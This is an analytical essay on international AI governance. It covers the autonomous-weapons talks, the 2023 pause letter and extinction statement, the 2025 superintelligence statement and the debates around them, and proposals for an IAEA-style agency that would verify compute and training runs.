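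Russia resisted hardest. Diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Antena 3 also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. But the same article reports that European and NATO states supported or were open to a new protocol, so some of these governments may have been less firmly opposed than the list implies. China and Iran were among those open to a protocol.

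The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a compromise under which the parties will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. According to the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

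Guterres's deadline will therefore pass without a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remains possible. The parties have gone further than in 2023, when they asked only for elements of an instrument. But they kept the consensus rule, so Russia or any other party can object again in 2028.

Max Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another forum. Governments have done this before: Canada led negotiations on the 1997 landmine treaty outside the CCW, and Norway did the same for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, the General Assembly adopted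 it by majority vote. The Assembly is also open to states that have not joined the CCW. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of those states from the November negotiations.

A treaty made this way could be ready fairly soon. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can agree on one in 15 months, and rejected an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate alone. But the treaty would bind only the states that chose to join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine or cluster-munitions treaties, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

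## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, in March 2023, people worried about general-purpose AI had no treaty or ongoing diplomatic talks to build on, as campaigners against autonomous weapons did. An open letter that month and a one-sentence statement in May became the best-known calls of the decade. Many of the field's leading figures signed one or both, but neither text proposed an international institution.

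### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, and the letter became public on the 28th. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

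The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Companies could still sell existing products and develop less powerful systems. The signatories wrote that if the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computation used for new models, and the signatories said that this point had come.

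During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety rules. Outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody in 2023 knew how to test a language model against this standard, which criminal courts use. In a footnote, the signatories cited the OECD's AI Principles as a legal precedent, but those principles set a much weaker standard, that systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

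The signatories also wanted developers to help governments regulate AI far more strictly. They listed measures that a single country could introduce by itself: new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

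The pause was the letter's only proposal that had to apply across borders. The signatories wanted it to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", which presumably meant Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, but they did not say who would verify it. If companies refused to pause, each government would have to impose a moratorium on its own developers. The signatories did not say what should happen if a government declined.

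It was also unclear which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation used in training is a good guide to a model's power, so the pause could apply above some threshold. It did not propose a number, and one could not easily be based on GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published how much computation it had used and the best available figure was an outside estimate.

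The length of the pause was another difficulty. Some people feared that other countries would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. But it also accepted that the regulation it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A six-month pause would therefore have ended before most of the new rules existed, and a longer one would have given rivals more time.

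### Cloning, germline editing and eugenics

The pause letter said that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Germline modification makes genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit, and gain-of-function experiments can make a virus more contagious or dangerous in order to study it.

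These examples show that people can hold back from a technology, but they involved little strong international governance. UN members began discussing a treaty against human cloning in 2001, disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States, acting without a treaty, stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later. National laws and the disapproval of other scientists have mostly prevented germline editing, although He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies in China. Eugenics is the weakest example, because governments themselves practised it, including by sterilising people against their will, and nobody suspended it while experts worked out how to do it safely.

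Also, few companies stood to lose much money from a ban on human cloning, whereas in 2023 some of the world's largest companies were competing to sell language models.

In the same week, the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) included an item on a closer precedent, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945. In both, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the American government not to use it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report also argued for international control of nuclear weapons. The letter mentioned neither document.

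### More than 30,000 names, some of them false

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter early on, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

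Some of the early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeated Vice's finding that these included the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. LeCun's name was plausible because he had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles. The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that some people had then maliciously added names. It says it now confirms signatures by email, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review them.

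The false names were embarrassing but reveal little about the genuine signatures. The more important problem is that anyone could sign. The institute counted more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives in the first days, but did not say how many of them worked on AI.

### The follow-up paper for governments

On 12 April the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper with seven recommendations, most of which expanded on items in the letter. Under its proposals, independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release, and developers would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not need to prove negligence. The paper also recommended that if governments set up national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to safety.

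The recommendations on computing power were the most ambitious. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, cloud companies would check their customers' identities, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute thought American export controls were insufficient. The controls required a licence only for sales to certain destinations, so they did not reveal large training runs inside the United States, and Chinese companies had already got around them by renting chips from cloud providers.

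Such a system would work poorly if only some countries adopted it, since a developer who failed the assessment in one country could rent chips in another. Even so, the paper mentions a new international institution only once, in a clause saying that countries should set up AI agencies and eventually have them "coordinated within a dedicated international body". It does not name this body, give it any powers or set a date for it.

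Some of the people quoted at the front of the paper took a more international view. Bengio wanted countries to discuss AI as they had discussed nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Russell argued that it was "in no country's interest for any country" to release systems that people cannot control, and compared such a release to Chernobyl, which had damaged the nuclear industry everywhere. The paper's own historical examples ranged from an international ban on biological weapons and a pause in human genetic engineering to national governments' approval of new drugs.

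The institute admitted that governments might not be able to carry out all this advice within six months, but it thought a pause would "hold the moving target still".

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a statement signed by more than 350 people, according to Goudarzi (2023). It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

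David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of using a single sentence, which he hoped would attract broader agreement than a letter. Anyone who signed the pause letter had to accept, or at least tolerate, several paragraphs about what AI could do and what governments should do about it. The Future of Life Institute conceded that not all the letter's signatories agreed with every word. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers added that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could show them how many experts shared those concerns. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

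The short text attracted people who had not signed the letter. Bill Gates had said in April that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, but he signed in May. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta had signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names.

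The extinction statement contains no specific policy proposal. Someone who considers preventing extinction a priority may want a treaty, a national licensing system or only more research. OpenAI's Sam Altman could sign it and go on developing larger models, while the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause, could strongly support it. Eight days before the statement came out, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for the most powerful AI, but the statement does not mention one.

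### What pandemics and nuclear war imply

The comparison still suggests that governments should be responsible. Few people would leave preventing nuclear war to companies, or expect one country to stop a pandemic alone. Beyond that, the two examples suggest different approaches.

States control nuclear weapons through a treaty against proliferation, inspections, export controls and, at times, agreed limits on the largest arsenals. A similar approach to AI would have governments closely control a few dangerous facilities. For pandemics, states rely mainly on reporting. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks promptly, but the organisation cannot investigate inside a country without its consent. A similar approach to AI would be closer to a system for reporting accidents. Nuclear policy also includes deterrence, in which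 some states keep nuclear weapons so that others will fear them. A government could therefore take the nuclear comparison as a reason to build the most powerful AI first.

In online comments on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, one reader was surprised that the statement left out climate change. Another answered that AI was more like nuclear and biological risks, because it involved far fewer actors than climate change and a disaster could come more suddenly. Others thought fewer people would have signed if the statement had mentioned the climate. The choice of comparison also affects what kind of governance people think of, since climate policy has meant scientific assessments and national targets, while the nuclear example suggests inspectors.

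Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, went a little further in the press release. He said that reducing the risk would require "global action", that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that it was not too early to set up institutions, though he did not say which ones.

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute published demands that the statement lacked. Its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) recommended international agreements like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and intergovernmental organisations like the IAEA. The institute also wanted governments to approve the most powerful systems before release and to pause development of systems well beyond the existing ones. These were the institute's own views, which the statement's signatories had not endorsed. The institute gave the Biological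 Weapons Convention too much credit, praising its strong norms without mentioning its lack of inspectors or the secret Soviet weapons programme.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The first work cited in the pause letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its title refers to systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, were displeased that the letter cited it. They replied on 31 March on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation founded by Gebru.

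Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made chatbots seem more capable than they were, encouraged people to trust them, and shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They said companies were meanwhile exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

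They wanted regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and artists whose work companies had used without permission. They did not propose an international body either.

The critics were wrong to claim that the letter addressed none of these present harms. It asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, and it called for liability and watermarks, the latter of which the critics supported. Their criticism of the letter's emphasis was more justified, because the pause applied only to models that did not yet exist and would have done nothing for someone harmed by an existing system.

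The Future of Life Institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against current harms. Hendrycks made a similar argument about the extinction statement. They were right in principle, since a government can both require companies to disclose their training data and limit the most powerful models. But ministers and journalists have limited time, and a warning about extinction easily takes up most of it. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

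### The British Computer Society's letter

Other critics thought the danger itself was exaggerated. In 2015, Andrew Ng had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he wrote in a letter to readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he respected several of the scientists who had signed the extinction statement but could not see how AI would plausibly kill everyone. He asked for a discussion of realistic risks.

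The following month the British Computer Society, the professional body for information technology workers, published an open letter that eventually had over 1,370 signatories. They said that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, well-funded regulation and international collaboration.

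This would treat AI developers rather like doctors or engineers, who need recognised qualifications and can lose their standing for misconduct. It is a reasonable way to deal with careless work, but it is less suited to a race between companies or states, because a qualified engineer may still have an employer who wants the next model quickly. The signatories were also more confident than their evidence allowed. A modest chance of extinction is enough to justify calling it a priority, but saying that AI is no existential threat requires ruling out nearly every way extinction could happen, which the letter was too short to attempt.

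### Did the companies want to shut out rivals?

Many people distrusted the extinction statement because the heads of AI companies had signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end humanity makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors.

A more serious suspicion was regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that suit it. A writer in the Daily Telegraph argued that large companies can afford heavy regulation, while the cost may put a new competitor out of business. Much of the cost of a licence or an audit is the same for a business of any size, so an established company may be glad to pay it if it keeps others out.

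Supporters replied that most of the signatories were academics, who had nothing to gain from such rules. One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* was not fully convinced, since a professor could sign a statement about a distant catastrophe without changing anything about their own research. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had also described academics in the field as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money.

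Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies time to catch up. The Musk Foundation had been the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms, and in July 2023 he announced a rival company, xAI. But Bengio and Russell did not run companies that would benefit, and critics offered no evidence that Musk had dictated the letter's content.

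Neither text could shut out competitors by itself. The extinction statement contains no rules, and a pause would have restricted the leading developers most. The charge of shutting out competitors has more force against the detailed proposals that followed, including the Future of Life Institute's own recommendation that governments approve powerful systems in advance. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting models below a certain size, so that only companies already spending enormous sums have to apply for approval. A company's commercial motive is a reason to rely more on evidence from people outside the company, but it does not show that the company's warning is false.

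### The Mozilla statement on openness

The argument about competition soon became one about open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets other people run and modify the model. In May, the Future of Life Institute had asked governments to prohibit publishing the weights of the most powerful systems unless developers met especially strict safety requirements.

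Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in defence of openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's first AI Safety Summit. The signatories, who included LeCun and Ng, accepted that people could misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. LeCun's employer, Meta, was publishing the weights of its own models, so this side had commercial interests too.

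Opponents of open publication reply that a company can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Meta had already lost control of one model in March 2023, when someone leaked its LLaMA weights online. International inspectors might be able to watch a few dozen data centres, but they could not watch every copy of a published model.

The Mozilla signatories were nonetheless right that outside researchers cannot properly check a company's safety claims without access. In 2023 the published models were generally weaker than GPT-4, so governments could restrict more powerful models and leave the published ones alone without much danger. The two sides therefore disagreed most about systems that nobody had yet published.

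### From a pause to a prohibition

No pause took place. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not commit to the letter's terms. By 30 May the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and companies later spent far more on training. OpenAI interrupted some of its training in 2026, but in response to security incidents involving its own systems.

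The letter did attract governments' attention. According to the institute, UNESCO used it to urge member states to act faster on their existing ethics recommendation. After the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

Some people who worry about extinction think the pause letter did harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he declined to sign the letter in 2023 but was glad it existed, and later decided he had been wrong about that. He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement because it let opponents pretend that anyone who mentioned the danger wanted an immediate pause.

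The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The organisers had learned from CAIS, and their introduction gives the same purpose as the 2023 preamble in nearly the same words, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share a concern.

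| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Not specified | Not specified |
| How long | At least six months | Not specified | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
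| Signatures | 31,810 in total | More than 350 at release | 134,015 by mid-2026 |

The prohibition is stricter than the pause because it has no end date, but it would affect fewer systems. Companies could keep improving ordinary AI as long as they did not build superintelligence. But nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the prohibition would still need a measurable limit, such as a compute threshold, set low enough to leave a margin for surprises.

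The signatories had also changed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell and Wozniak again, together with Hinton. It also lists the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put the prince first in its headline. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies hope to build.

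Public support was a new condition. To show how little there was, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but this does not follow, because some of the other respondents may have wanted more regulation without opposing a race, and others may have had no opinion.

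Even supporters described the request in different ways. In the same announcement, Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signatories had avoided the difficult part. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that such coordination might create a global organisation whose power nobody could check. He also doubted that researchers could show superintelligence to be safe if they were not allowed to work towards it. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws were far easier to enforce.

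Ball has the stronger argument on enforcement. A country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, but a national ban on superintelligence gives little protection if another country builds it. Tegmark is right that people can state a goal before they have a plan, but this goal depends on international enforcement much more than his example does, and the 2025 statement contains no more on enforcement than the 2023 letter.

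Politicians have since begun to propose laws. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international agreement, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for such bans as head of ControlAI. Miotti also welcomed similar legislation announced in the United States by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

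Twenty-two national leaders, including the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore, came closer to describing an institution in a joint statement, covered in September 2026 by CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. They asked UN member states to explore creating a body that would set standards for frontier AI, help verify compliance and convene governments when systems crossed certain capability thresholds. CNA did not name the leaders of the United States or China, where most frontier AI companies are based, among the signatories.

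## The proposal for an AI agency like the IAEA, and the heads of AI companies

Several people proposed an international institution in the two months between the pause letter and the extinction statement. In April 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, called for an International Agency for AI. In May OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea in the US Senate, and six days later he and two colleagues published their own version, modelled on the IAEA.

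### From The Economist to the Senate

In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an article for The Economist, Marcus and Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, large technology companies, academics and the public. It would develop technical tools as well as policies. For instance, it would work out how to audit a chatbot that an employer might use to judge job applicants, and measure how much misinformation AI was producing. It would also give quick advice on new developments such as AutoGPT, which let amateurs use AI systems to control other AI systems.

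Marcus and Reuel complained mainly about inconsistency. Governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year, and Italy had banned ChatGPT, but there was little coordination. They thought this would leave loopholes and push companies to build a different model for each jurisdiction. They mentioned both the IAEA and the softer aviation body, ICAO, as precedents, without choosing between them. Most of what they described was closer to a research and advisory body than to an inspectorate.

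The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* that a powerful authority could monitor how people use AI and punish uses it had not approved. The worry was reasonable in the case of misinformation, because Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency consider penalties for spreading it on a large scale, and governments disagree about what counts as false.

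On 16 May, Marcus and Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that Altman had told him beforehand that he liked the idea of an international agency. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but did not expect him to do it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin asked how anyone could give an international body authority over AI developers everywhere. Marcus said the question was above his pay grade. Altman said that the United States should act first but that "to be effective we do need something global". He cited the IAEA as a precedent, admitted that the idea sounded naive, and argued that American power over chips and AI companies made it workable.

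Senator Lindsey Graham objected that nothing would work without China. Altman replied that the agency did not have to be a world organisation, as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. This was a considerable retreat from the IAEA model, because members of the IAEA help to govern it, whereas the United States can use its power over chips to make other countries follow American rules without giving them any say in them.

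Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was more cautious still. He recommended that the United States consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability. He asked policymakers only to consider how to license AI globally and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

### OpenAI's three proposals

Altman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They proposed three things:

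- The leading developers should coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year.
- An international authority, "something like an IAEA", should oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure their systems.
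- Researchers should find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

The yearly limit was the most original idea. It would let development continue at a speed that safety researchers and the rest of society might be able to keep up with. However, OpenAI did not suggest a rate or a unit, and there is no agreed unit of capability. A regulator could instead limit something measurable, such as a company's spending on training, but models would keep improving. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that costs fall tenfold every two years. At that rate, a company with a frozen training budget would still get about three times as much for its money each year as the year before.

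OpenAI proposed that companies and open-source projects should need no licence or audit for models below a "significant capability threshold". Every system then in existence fell below it, and OpenAI compared the risks of these systems to those of other internet technologies. Individual countries, not the agency, would decide what an AI may say, which avoided the Reason Foundation's objection.

These exclusions benefited OpenAI, which could keep selling GPT-4, but they also exempted its smaller competitors. In June, Marcus still worried that the biggest companies would write the rules. He thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but said this mattered little if Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted to race ahead.

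Altman and his colleagues rejected the idea of stopping superintelligence altogether. They wrote that this would require something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Their own proposal has the same difficulty, because an agency that inspects every project above a threshold must first find them all, although developers have less reason to hide from an inspector who may let them continue.

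### How the IAEA works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), governments established the IAEA in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that states were not using it for weapons. The agency adopted its first inspection procedures in 1959, for a single research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. It approved a general system in 1961, but only for fairly small reactors.

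Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965, and the treaty came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and states with nuclear weapons promise to pursue disarmament.

IAEA inspectors mainly check governments' accounts of their nuclear material. A government declares its nuclear material and facilities, records what enters and leaves each site, and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the accounts, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA has more than 275 inspectors for about 190 states.

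If IAEA inspectors find that a state is breaking the rules, the agency's director general tells its Board of Governors, which consists of member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but it cannot compel a state to comply.

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agency built the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

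### Eight kilograms of plutonium, or 29,000 chips?

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors have to visit often enough that a state could not divert this much unnoticed between visits.

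Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA should divide its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram. But the figures depend on budgets and politics as well as physics. According to Moore, even halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

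An AI agency would first have to decide what to count. Chips are the easiest choice, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) compares the supply chains for nuclear goods and AI chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on how governments could use control of computing power. Each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But the same chips can train a frontier model or serve millions of ordinary users, so an inspector who has counted them still doesn't know how they are being used.

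Training runs are closer to the danger. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about five times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4. An H100, the leading AI chip of that time, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at most, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. At that speed, about 29,000 chips would reach the threshold in 100 days. This is a rough equivalent of the 8 kilograms, but less convenient, because 10,000 chips could do the same work in 290 days. Inspectors would need to know how people had used the chips over many months.

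Belfield describes a possible method in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the company could keep the rest of its work secret.

The threshold would also go out of date. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1957, but better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold would let through increasingly dangerous models. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. This would limit costs to companies, but it makes little sense if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on whether it is among the largest.

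Finished models are the hardest to count, since they are computer files that people can copy or steal. But testing a model reveals much more about the danger than counting chips does. An agency would probably have to count chips to find the large training runs, use the size of each run to decide which models to examine, and test those models to decide what the developer may do next.

### What critics said about the nuclear comparison

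Some critics reject the comparison because AI is software, which is easy to hide. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of frontier training. If past trends continue, he writes, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants generate. A run of that size would be difficult to hide. He concedes that his proposals would be much less convincing if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could spread training over many sites. His reply also doesn't help with a dangerous model that somebody has already stolen.

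Private ownership is another difference. Durbin pointed out at the Senate hearing that the American government had been involved in nuclear research from the beginning, whereas companies developed the leading AI systems. This is not much of a legal obstacle, because governments can accept inspection by treaty and then require their companies to admit inspectors, as they already do with private chemical plants. The small number of companies, perhaps five to ten by Belfield's count, may even make inspection easier. A bigger problem is that inspectors might leak trade secrets, which Belfield thinks calls for more research and some pilot projects.

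Iraq is the most damaging example for the IAEA. Its government accepted inspections while running a secret weapons programme, which the agency uncovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the aftermath of the war had highlighted the system's limitations. Inspectors had mostly checked whether the material Iraq declared was still there, rather than whether Iraq had declared everything. The IAEA later adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

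North Korea's case shows a different weakness, because the IAEA detected the problem but nobody stopped it. The agency found in 1993 that North Korea was not complying and reported it to the Security Council, but the country eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

Belfield answers that most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspections make cheating slower and riskier even if they cannot prevent it. But inspections may be less useful for AI. A government that diverts nuclear material usually still has a lot of work to do before it has a usable weapon, which gives others time to respond, whereas a developer that completes a forbidden training run can use the model almost immediately.

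Critics also say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons by 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. In 2024 Belfield saw "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected tests of new models to provide more evidence. He was probably too hopeful, since Russia and the United States agree that nuclear weapons are dangerous and still limit what inspectors can see.

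The IAEA was founded more than three years after Eisenhower's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force more than sixteen years after it. At the same pace, OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 would have led to an agency around the end of 2026 and a treaty in 2039. OpenAI thought AI might outperform most experts by 2033, six years before such a treaty.

Belfield accepts that building the institutions could take decades, but he thinks governments can start small, as the IAEA did with one reactor eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Government AI safety institutes, which test new models, could agree on common methods and later let an international agency check that everyone uses them.

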